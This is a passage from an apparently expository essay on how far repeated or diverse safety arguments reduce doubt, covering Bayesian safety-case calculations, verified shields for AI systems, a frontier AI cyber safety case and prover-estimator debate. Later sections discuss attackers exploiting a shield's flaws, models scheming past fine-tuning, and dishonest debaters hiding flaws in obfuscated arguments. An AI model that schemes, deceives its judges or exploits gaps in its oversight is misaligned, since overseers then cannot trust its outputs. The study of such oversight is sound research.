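A core that contradicts itself is more dangerous, because it implies the result whatever the auxiliary assumptions are. A safety theorem might therefore survive every change of model and still show nothing about safety. Each time a researcher following the rules found that another auxiliary assumption was unnecessary, they would become more confident that the core was responsible for the result. The first precondition excludes such a core only if the researcher knows that it implies the result on its own, and a researcher who hasn't noticed the contradiction doesn't know this.

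Removing part of the core can show whether the result depends on it. Lehtinen describes how climate scientists do this with control runs, which leave out the added carbon dioxide and typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. Mathematicians can do better, because a single counterexample proves that an assumption is necessary, whereas repeated agreement only suggests it. Plaut and colleagues gave such counterexamples for local generalization and for restricting the mentor's policy. Finding a concrete system that satisfies all the assumptions shows that the core is consistent.

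The rules are also hard to apply to safety because they measure confidence that the core is necessary, while an engineer who wants assurance needs the core to be sufficient when combined with true facts about the system. A vehicle needs working brakes to stop in time, for example, but they are not enough if the sensors fail. Engineers who know that a condition is necessary know what to monitor, but not whether monitoring it will keep anyone safe.

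### When observations can support a proved result

Lehtinen agrees with Orzack and Sober that a new derivation provides no direct evidence about the world. In his terms, it provides non-empirical confirmation, which is better support for beliefs about what depends on what. Empirical confirmation also requires observations, and agreement between models can affect how far their support extends.

His main example is a set of climate models that imply both the warming already observed and further warming in the future. If both results depend on the same core, the temperature record supports that core and, through it, the forecast. Deriving both results in several models makes it more likely that the results share this core. If only one of them is robust, the other might come from a false auxiliary assumption, and the record might then have no bearing on the forecast.

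The braking vehicle shows how this could work for a safety claim. In both the continuous and the sampled model, braking at 5 m/s² stops the vehicle in 10 metres from a speed of 10 m/s and in 40 metres from 20 m/s. Engineers can safely test the slower case. If the vehicle stops in 10 metres, this supports the assumed braking rate and therefore the untested claim about the higher speed. But if the brakes weaken when hot, the faster case depends on an effect that the slower test would barely reveal.

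Testing one result sometimes provides little evidence for a more important one because their proofs use different assumptions. It is easy to count the questions that Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor, but dangerous to test whether it avoids catastrophe. The limit on questions depends on how few mistakes the learning algorithm makes and how many well-separated inputs there can be. Only the proof about catastrophe uses local generalization, so in an environment where similar inputs need very different answers, an agent could ask as few questions as predicted and still be unsafe.

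In *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, McLoone (2023) argues that reasoning of this kind is unsound in general, though it works when the hypotheses are probabilistically related in the right way. One of his examples is Kepler's use of data about the orbit of Mars to support a claim about the Earth's. Lehtinen also reports McLoone's objection that evidence cannot support an assumption everybody knows to be false, because its probability stays at zero. Lehtinen replies that no model could then be confirmed, because every model contains idealisations. He suggests that researchers may instead judge it unlikely that the remaining false assumptions are necessary, but he admits that he has only a sketch of how this would work.

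Lehtinen concludes that another demonstration of robustness can lower confidence in a result as well as raise it, because a later proof might show that the tested result follows without the core. The test would then no longer support the core, and the untested result would lose the support it had received through the core.

### A second proof for someone who trusts the first

Suppose an engineer accepts a proof that a system is safe if the core $C$ and an auxiliary assumption $A_1$ are true. A second proof replaces $A_1$ with an incompatible assumption $A_2$. The engineer now knows that the system is safe if $C$ is true and either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is. For example, a network may run on one of two processors that add numbers in different orders. If the engineer is 60% sure it will be the first and 30% sure it will be the second, the second proof raises the chance that the processor is covered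 from 60% to 90%. This gain does not depend on any disputed theory of agreement.

If $A_1$ and $A_2$ cover every possibility, the engineer doesn't need to know which is true and can concentrate on the core. But if both are false, neither theorem applies to the real system. This is usual in biology and common in AI safety, since real overseers are neither faultless nor random. Agreement then gives some reason to hope that the conclusion still holds under the true auxiliary assumption, but philosophers disagree about how good a reason it is.

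Agreement between two models is a good reason to believe a result holds for the real system if that system lies between the models and the result cannot fail there. If a vehicle approaching a wall has a braking rule that is safe with readings every half second, the rule is also safe with readings every quarter second, because these include all the half-second readings and the extra ones can only make the controller brake earlier. A short argument like this is a transfer theorem, and it justifies applying the result to the real system, which agreement alone could not.

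No such argument is available in the file-deletion game of Garber, Subramani and colleagues. Always asking is optimal when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and also when the human knows everything relevant. In the case between them, where the human sees the full version number, the assistant does best by sometimes acting without asking. A theorist who had studied only the first two cases might wrongly conclude that the assistant should always ask.

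## Calculating how much a second proof reduces doubt

Suppose two proofs both conclude that a robot arm never hits a worker. The first assumes that a camera always detects the worker, and the second assumes that a pressure mat on the floor does. Both assume that the brakes stop the arm in time. An engineer assigns a probability of 0.9 to each detection assumption and 0.95 to the brake assumption, and treats all three as independent.

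The first proof applies with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the doubt is at most 14.5%. With both proofs, the claim is safe if the brakes work and at least one detector does. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the doubt is at most 5.95%. In general, if the shared assumption holds with probability $s$ and each of $n$ proofs has its own assumption that holds with probability $a$, then

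$$\text{doubt} \le (1-s) + s\,(1-a)^n$$

A third proof brings the bound down to 5.1%, and no number of further proofs brings it below 5%. Better evidence about the brakes lowers the bound much more. If that evidence raises their probability to 0.99, the bound for two proofs falls to 2%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warn against concluding that two proofs leave a 1% doubt because each leaves 10%. Here, that calculation omits the brakes and assumes that the two detectors fail independently. If the mat fails in half the cases where the camera does, perhaps because a power cut disables both, the bound is 9.75%.

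The proofs' own assumptions cannot be independent if they contradict each other, as they do in strict rival models. The probability that one of them holds is then the sum of their probabilities. For the two processors mentioned earlier, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, so the two proofs reduce doubt no more than one proof whose assumption has a probability of 0.9. If the two assumptions cover every possibility, the bound drops to $1-s$.

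All these figures are upper bounds, because a claim can be true even when every proof of it rests on a false assumption. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give two cases from biology. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that turned harmless bacteria virulent. All six depended on one method of purifying the substance, and critics objected that it might still contain traces of protein, but the conclusion was right. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure called the mesosome inside bacteria with both light and electron microscopes, but most scientists now think the shared method of preparing the samples created it.

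### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that replaces the upper bound with an estimate. It adds the risk if the safety argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by how likely that case is:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})$$

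A theorem that the arm never hits anyone makes the first term zero, so all the risk comes from the second. The bounds above set $P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})$ to 1. If the engineer thinks the arm would hit someone in only a tenth of the cases that neither proof covers, the 5.95% becomes about 0.6%, but the engineer needs separate evidence for that estimate of a tenth.

The second term matters most when the stated risk is very small. Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk. If the stated risk were 10%, the same chance of a flaw could raise the total to at most 10.09%.

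A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

Their main example is particle accelerators. Physicists had calculated a risk below two in a billion per year that an American collider would produce a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower,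 below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not undermine the conclusion that the risk was low.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even lower estimate from a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider, who put the chance of a black-hole disaster below $10^{-40}$. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a billion, the total chance of disaster would still be $10^{-18}$.

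Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. A proof checker nearly eliminates wrong calculations but does nothing about the other two. A second argument can help with those, especially if it assumes that the first one has failed. The first argument in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

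### A network for a test and a proof

The calculations so far have treated each assumption as either true or false. Littlewood and Wright used a more detailed model to study a common combination of evidence for safety-critical software: a formal proof and a long series of tests. They call the proof and the tests argument legs. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.

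The proof compares the software with a specification, which may be wrong. The tests need an oracle, which decides whether each output was correct and may also be wrong. Littlewood and Wright connect these in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends only on the items with arrows pointing to it.

| Item | What it depends on directly |
|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | nothing else in the network |
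| Is the oracle correct? | specification |
| How often does the system fail? | specification |
| Does it pass verification? | specification, failure rate |
| Does it pass the tests? | oracle, failure rate |
| Does the assessor accept the claim? | both results |

Twelve numbers describe an assessor's beliefs and the evidence. Three give the joint probabilities of the specification and the oracle being right or wrong. Six describe how reliable systems tend to be when the specification is right and when it is wrong. Two give the verifier's error rates against a correct specification, and the last is the number of tests. Littlewood and Wright also make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that every system passes the tests if the oracle is wrong.

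The doubt after both legs succeed is then

$$P(\text{claim false} \mid \text{both pass}) = \frac{P(\text{claim false and both pass})}{P(\text{both pass})}$$

In one of their examples, the specification is correct with probability 0.8. Half the systems built to a correct specification are perfect, compared with a fifth of those built to a wrong one. Imperfect systems have an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 37% of them fail more often than that. The verifier makes no mistakes when the specification is correct, and there are 4,602 tests. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such systems under two extreme beliefs about the oracle.

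| Systems that pass both legs | Oracle always right when the specification is wrong | Oracle always wrong when the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, perfect (400) | 400 | 400 |
| Correct specification, imperfect (400) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, perfect (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong specification, imperfect (160) | 28.5 | 160 |
| Total | 468.5 | 600 |
| Total for which the claim is false | 0.1 | 59 |
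| Doubt | 0.022% | 9.8% |

The specification is equally doubtful in both columns, but the doubt about the claim differs by a factor of more than 400. If the oracle is wrong a fifth of the time regardless of the specification, the doubt about the claim is 2.4%. With two proofs, the second team's formal statement plays much the same role as the oracle, so the reduction in doubt depends on how often that statement is right when the first team's is wrong.

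### How much the second leg adds

In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe this as reducing the doubt to about a third in a reasonably plausible case. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%.

The example is less plausible than it looks, because its probabilities make the oracle wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right and only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. The text says that errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together, with a covariance of 0.075, but the printed probabilities have a covariance of −0.075. With the sign corrected and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives a doubt of 9.1% for the two legs together, or 6.9% if the two kinds of error are independent. The second leg still helps in both cases, but much less than in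 the example.

In another of their examples, the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together, as one would expect. Each is right with probability 0.8, and both are wrong with probability 0.1. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%. An engineer who already had the test results would gain little from the proof.

### When good news lowers confidence

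Passing tests can even make an assessor less confident. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor starts 99.6% confident in the claim. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

If the specification is correct, the assessor expects a failure rate of about 1 in 2,500, which satisfies the claim but should produce about seven failures in the tests run. If the specification and the oracle are both correct, the chance of seeing no failures is less than 1%. A wrong oracle never reports a failure, so seeing none raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. Since a wrong oracle often occurs with a wrong specification, the probability of a wrong specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%.

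The same thing can happen when each leg raises confidence by itself. Another example gives these levels of confidence in the claim:

| | No verification | Successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

After the tests, the assessor gives a wrong specification a probability of only 0.04%. This assessor thinks that software is hardly ever perfect, so a system with a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of passing verification. A system with a wrong specification is certain to pass. Passing therefore multiplies the odds of a wrong specification by about 92, which raises its probability to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, and the 10,006 tests provide no evidence. The proof increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

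Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these beliefs seem unrealistic, such as the near certainty at the start that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce this effect. The pessimistic assumption that everything passes against a wrong specification also strengthens the effect. Engineers can check that assumption by planting faults in copies of the program and seeing whether the verifier rejects them. If it does, a successful verification is much less suspicious.

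They found no example of the reverse, in which successful tests lower the confidence that a successful proof had already raised. For the stronger claim that the system never fails, they prove that this cannot happen in their model. A perfect system passes every test, so

$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{P(\text{perfect})}{P(\text{passes})} \ge P(\text{perfect})$$

### Unanimous witnesses

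Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar effect in police line-ups. They took from experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt after $n$ witnesses all pick the suspect is

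$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.52^n + 0.01 \times 0.9^n}{0.99\,(0.52^n + 0.133^n) + 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.9^n}$$

The probability that the suspect is guilty is 79% after one witness and 94% after three, but it falls to 88% after five and 59% after ten, because ten honest witnesses would rarely all agree, even about a guilty suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

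A statistics blogger, in a post also titled *Too good to be true*, calls the conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suspects that they depend heavily on an independence assumption. The model does treat the witnesses as independent, given whether the line-up is biased. For confidence to fall towards a coin toss, a biased line-up must also carry no information at all. Gunn and colleagues note, in a parallel example about whether a Roman pot was made in Britain or Italy, that if the faulty test can still distinguish slightly between the two origins, confidence falls and then recovers as results accumulate.

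A series of successful proofs can be evidence that the definitions shared by all the models contradict each other. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a contradiction, in which case an automatic prover always succeeds. Otherwise, it finds a proof of a true claim in half the models it tries. Even if the claim is true, ten successes in ten attempts raise the probability of a contradiction to 91%, while three in three raise it to only 7.5%. This reasoning fails if the claim is easy to prove, since ten successes are then no surprise. Asking the prover to prove something known to be false would help to distinguish an easy claim from contradictory definitions.

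Gunn and colleagues also give an example from cryptography that has exactly the form of the shared-assumption bound. A standard test for prime numbers accepts a composite number with probability at most 1/4 each time, so $k$ repetitions should leave a risk of at most $4^{-k}$. But a random memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. If this has probability $p_f$, the risk is

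$$4^{-k}(1-p_f) + p_f$$

They estimate $p_f$ at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a program that stays in memory for a month. After 21 repetitions, the first term is smaller than $p_f$, so further repetitions are almost useless. Error-correcting memory lowers $p_f$.

### Two clues that point the other way together

Stegenga and Menon show that there are dangers besides a shared fault. In one example, a detective has a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. For the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%.

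But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 33%. The hair test and the blood test use different equipment and science, so looking for shared assumptions in the methods would not reveal the problem.

The strength of a clue $E$ for a hypothesis $H$ is its likelihood ratio, $P(E \mid H)/P(E \mid \neg H)$, which is 1.5 for each clue here. Two clues that each support $H$ are certain to support it more strongly together if they are independent given $H$ and also independent given $\neg H$. Their ratios then multiply:

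$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H)}$$

This would have given a ratio of 2.25 and a probability of 69%, but the actual ratio is 0.5. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, and they write about observations, not agreement between models. But the same arithmetic applies to any two findings that an assessor combines. Stegenga and Menon also doubt that researchers can usually tell whether the conditions hold.

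### When two probabilities may be multiplied

Adding a second safety device helps more reliably than adding a second argument. If either of two devices can shut down a reactor, the second cannot make a necessary shutdown less likely. But multiplying their failure rates is still wrong, as the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests. Suppose 1% of demands (occasions when the reactor must be shut down) are hard, and each device fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives one in a million. But both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, even if their failures on hard demands are independent.

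Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplication is justified. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, while its backup was simple and used no software. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex device fails on a random demand, and let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

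$$P(\text{both fail on a random demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The pair can fail only if the complex device fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect simple device fails whenever the complex one does. Perfection is a property of the device across all demands, so once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, a failure of the complex device on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that the simple one is perfect, even if that demand is hard.

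An AI system with a small verified shield has the same structure. If the AI proposes a dangerous action on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the shield is imperfect, the chance that a dangerous action gets through on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound holds even if the AI's mistakes are exactly the ones the shield misses. But it requires that nobody choose demands to exploit the shield's flaws. An attacker who has found a flaw will send inputs that trigger it, and the AI's failure rate in ordinary use is then a poor guide to its failure rate under attack.

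Having a valid proof is also not the same as being perfect, because the specification may be wrong. And nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly. If the AI fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the shield less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, take up this remaining dependence between beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby handle it by adding a probability $C$ for causes common to both devices:

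$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates when no common cause is present. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Lowering both estimates to $10^{-4}$ makes their product a thousand times smaller but only halves the bound, because the bound cannot fall below $C$.

A related result does not require a value for $C$. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% sure that $p_A p_B$ is below $10^{-8}$. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

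None of this justifies multiplying the doubts about two proofs concerning the same system. Each proof's assumptions are true or false of the whole system, and one misunderstanding of that system can lead to false assumptions in both proofs.

### Which numbers can be estimated for AI systems

Developers can measure some of the inputs. Littlewood and Rushby think that testing can establish failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 if the tests resemble real use and the oracle is sound. The benchmarks described earlier give error rates for formal statements written by AI, and the experiments with AI-written programs show how often separate programs fail together. These measurements are reasonable starting points for similar tasks, but they do not give the probability that a particular specification is wrong.

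The probability of imperfection is much closer to a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby wrote that there was no experience in assessing it, so they used a cautious 1% in their example. The chance that a shared assumption is false, and the chance of harm if it is false, are usually judgements too. Independence is no easier to establish, and Harris argues that the kind needed for results derived from different models is unfeasible.

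*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using such judgements anyway. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to supply them, but when doing nothing is also a choice, there is no better basis for the decision.

An assessor can find out which judgement matters most by varying each one. For the two robot-arm proofs, raising the probability of each detector assumption from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the bound from 8.8% to 5.0%. Raising the probability that the brakes work by the same amount lowers it from 20.8% to 2.0%, so the engineer should test the brakes before looking for a third proof.

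## Reporting cross-checks in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Regulators then began to require operators to identify their own hazards and to choose and justify controls. Safety cases have since spread to oil rigs, railways, defence, cars and some American medical devices.

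### Two-legged arguments in practice

British regulators and standards have often called for two lines of argument for one claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several versions. Defence Standard 00-55 suggested one argument based on logical proof and another based on a statistical analysis of failures. For the software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, one argument concerned the quality of the design process, and the other was based on a direct evaluation of the finished system. The rules for air traffic software allowed a detailed main argument and a deliberately simple second one, which only had to make up for serious weaknesses in the first.

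If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. If there is a 1% chance that the tests don't resemble real use, that confidence drops to about 98%, and more tests of the same kind can't raise it above 99%.

A proof can help with that remainder. Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that testing leaves when the tests are representative. If the proof makes the claim certain whenever the specification is right, then

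$$\text{doubt} \le P(\text{both assumptions false}) + \alpha\,P(\text{only the specification wrong})$$

In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false. Testing alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the two assumptions are independent. If the tests are unrepresentative in half the cases where the specification is wrong, the combined confidence drops to 94.5%. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence of this kind, which Littlewood and Wright later modelled.

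Testing can also refute the proof. One failure of a type that the proof ruled out reduces confidence in the proof to zero, and the testing leg must then support the claim alone. With one failure, it takes 6,635 successful demands to restore 99% confidence in the claim. Comparing two proofs in rival models cannot provide this check, because neither proof involves running the system. An engineer who reports a cross-check therefore still needs a testing leg.

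### A first attempt for frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in an argument that an AI system cannot give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers build a logically valid argument, then search for defeaters (reasons to doubt any part of it). The engineers estimate probabilities only after dealing with the defeaters.

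One part of the argument claimed that the developer would detect any new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This required detection within one day, a revised safety case within five more, and removal within one more. Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these three stages gives 22% overall. Adding the doubts instead, which is more cautious, leaves no confidence. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence would require about 99.3% in each of seven components: three pieces of evidence, one for each stage, and four conditions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

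To estimate such probabilities, they set up a panel of 50 simulated experts, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing different roles. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of one another's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus. It then rated seven of eight defeaters in the cyber argument 62% to 73% likely to succeed, and the eighth, about models scheming to get past fine-tuning, 19% likely. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so the procedure is repeatable. But 50 copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes, as the experiments with AI-written programs suggest.

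Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse sub-arguments for one claim might raise confidence in it. For example, a developer could look for new attacks both in criminal chat groups and in reports shared by company security teams. If each method had a 48% chance of success and they failed independently, confidence in detection would rise to 73%, and confidence in the seven-day claim would rise from 22% to 33%. Adding more detection methods could not raise confidence in the seven-day claim above 45%, because revision and removal would still have to succeed.

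### Calculating confidence one step at a time

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) replace the two rules that Barrett and colleagues used. Reviewers still have to accept the argument as logically sound before anyone calculates confidence. An assessor then estimates the probability of a useful claim, such as "the software has no unreachable code", given what the tests measured. Moving up the argument, the assessor combines the subclaims by a rule that depends on how they support the claim above them, then multiplies the result by the confidence in a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which that step is valid.

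The choice of rule matters a great deal. The table applies each one to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each removes doubts about the whole claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| As above, but they may overlap completely | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important hazard | Average the confidences | 85% |
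| Each stage depends on the earlier ones | Multiply the conditional confidences (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | Add the doubts | 55% |

The stages of the seven-day claim depend on one another in sequence, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that 22% is the exact answer for those estimates.

An assessor can multiply the doubts in two proofs of one claim only after moving every assumption the proofs share into the sideclaim. In the robot-arm example, both proofs need the brakes to work, and making the brakes the sideclaim gives the earlier figure of 94.05%. If the assessor instead counts the brakes inside each proof, each has a doubt of 14.5%, and multiplying the two gives 2.1%, about a third of the correct bound of 5.95%.

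The rule for sideclaims can also lower confidence too much. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and independent, which gives 89.5%, less than testing gave alone. The rule treats a failure of independence as if it invalidated both legs. If the legs only overlapped, testing would still provide 95%, and the combined figure would be about 99%. So it makes sense to calculate the effect of independence separately, and to keep the sideclaim for conditions without which both legs fail.

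### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve earlier techniques for calculating confidence and found counterexamples to nine. Six of the techniques let good evidence in one place hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. In one example, a technique rated support for the overall safety claim at 0.77 out of 1 even though the evidence about one of the 21 hazards was strongly unfavourable. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the rating fell to 0.08. Another technique gave 90% confidence in safety when the list of hazards was almost certainly complete, and 86% when it was almost certainly incomplete.

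Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would give almost no confidence in that last case, because completeness is a sideclaim. They add that reviewers would reject an argument with one very weak hazard claim before anyone calculated. That is a good answer, but it relies on reviewers to catch the weak claim. If they let it through, averaging would hide it just as the older technique did.

Graydon and Holloway also complained that nobody had shown such numbers to be trustworthy enough for decisions about deployment. They proposed checking whether different analysts get similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about one system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Practitioners seem to share their caution. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative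 opinion of quantitative methods and one a positive opinion.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. They allow "true" or "false" only when the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trusted and its methods are sound. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain, however strong the other evidence is. An assessor may assume a claim without strong evidence if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. Not knowing whether experts find more cracks in person than in images is enough to make the top claim uncertain.

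This is less informative than a probability when good estimates exist. It suits shared assumptions whose probability nobody knows how to estimate, such as several in the safety argument for AI debate.

### Debate with unlimited and limited computing power

Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and the winner receives the reward. The safety claim is that this reward makes giving correct answers the best strategy.

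Suppose the answer in a debate depends on a calculation of a million steps. One debater states the result at the halfway point, and the other picks the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and proved that this recursion works when the debaters have unlimited computing power. If the debaters can also cross-examine each other, a judge with modest computing power can get the right answer to any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check.

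The proof fails for debaters with realistic computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater can use a standard test to show quickly that the number is composite, but the test does not reveal the factors, so the honest debater cannot say which interval claim is false. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the factors and win, but no known method finds them fast enough for a debater with limited power.

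This is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly find it. The original claim therefore has a counterexample in the more realistic model, provided that factoring is hard. Obfuscated arguments also came up in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

One repair, doubly-efficient debate, drops the recursion. Without it, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a human could check. For a large computer program, they would have to explain every part of the code in advance.

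### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change the roles. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She divides that subclaim further, and the process continues until a human judges a small piece of the argument. Alice earns a reward when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

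This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 0.01.

The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for all provers. An honest Alice needs to know the answers to all her subclaims, and her argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A majority vote among three subclaims has $\rho = 2$. A chain of ten true subclaims that are all necessary has $\rho = 10$. With $d$ levels of division, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against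 any Bob, on nearly all questions. For every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the designers like if Bob has enough computing power. Leaving $\eta$ aside, an Alice who is right 60% of the time gets at most 60% of the reward that honesty would guarantee.

The limit on dishonest provers does not require stability. A developer who trains on unstable arguments should see a low average reward and get a useless system instead of a deceptive one. But the limit holds on average over all questions, so we cannot use it to identify which answers are wrong.

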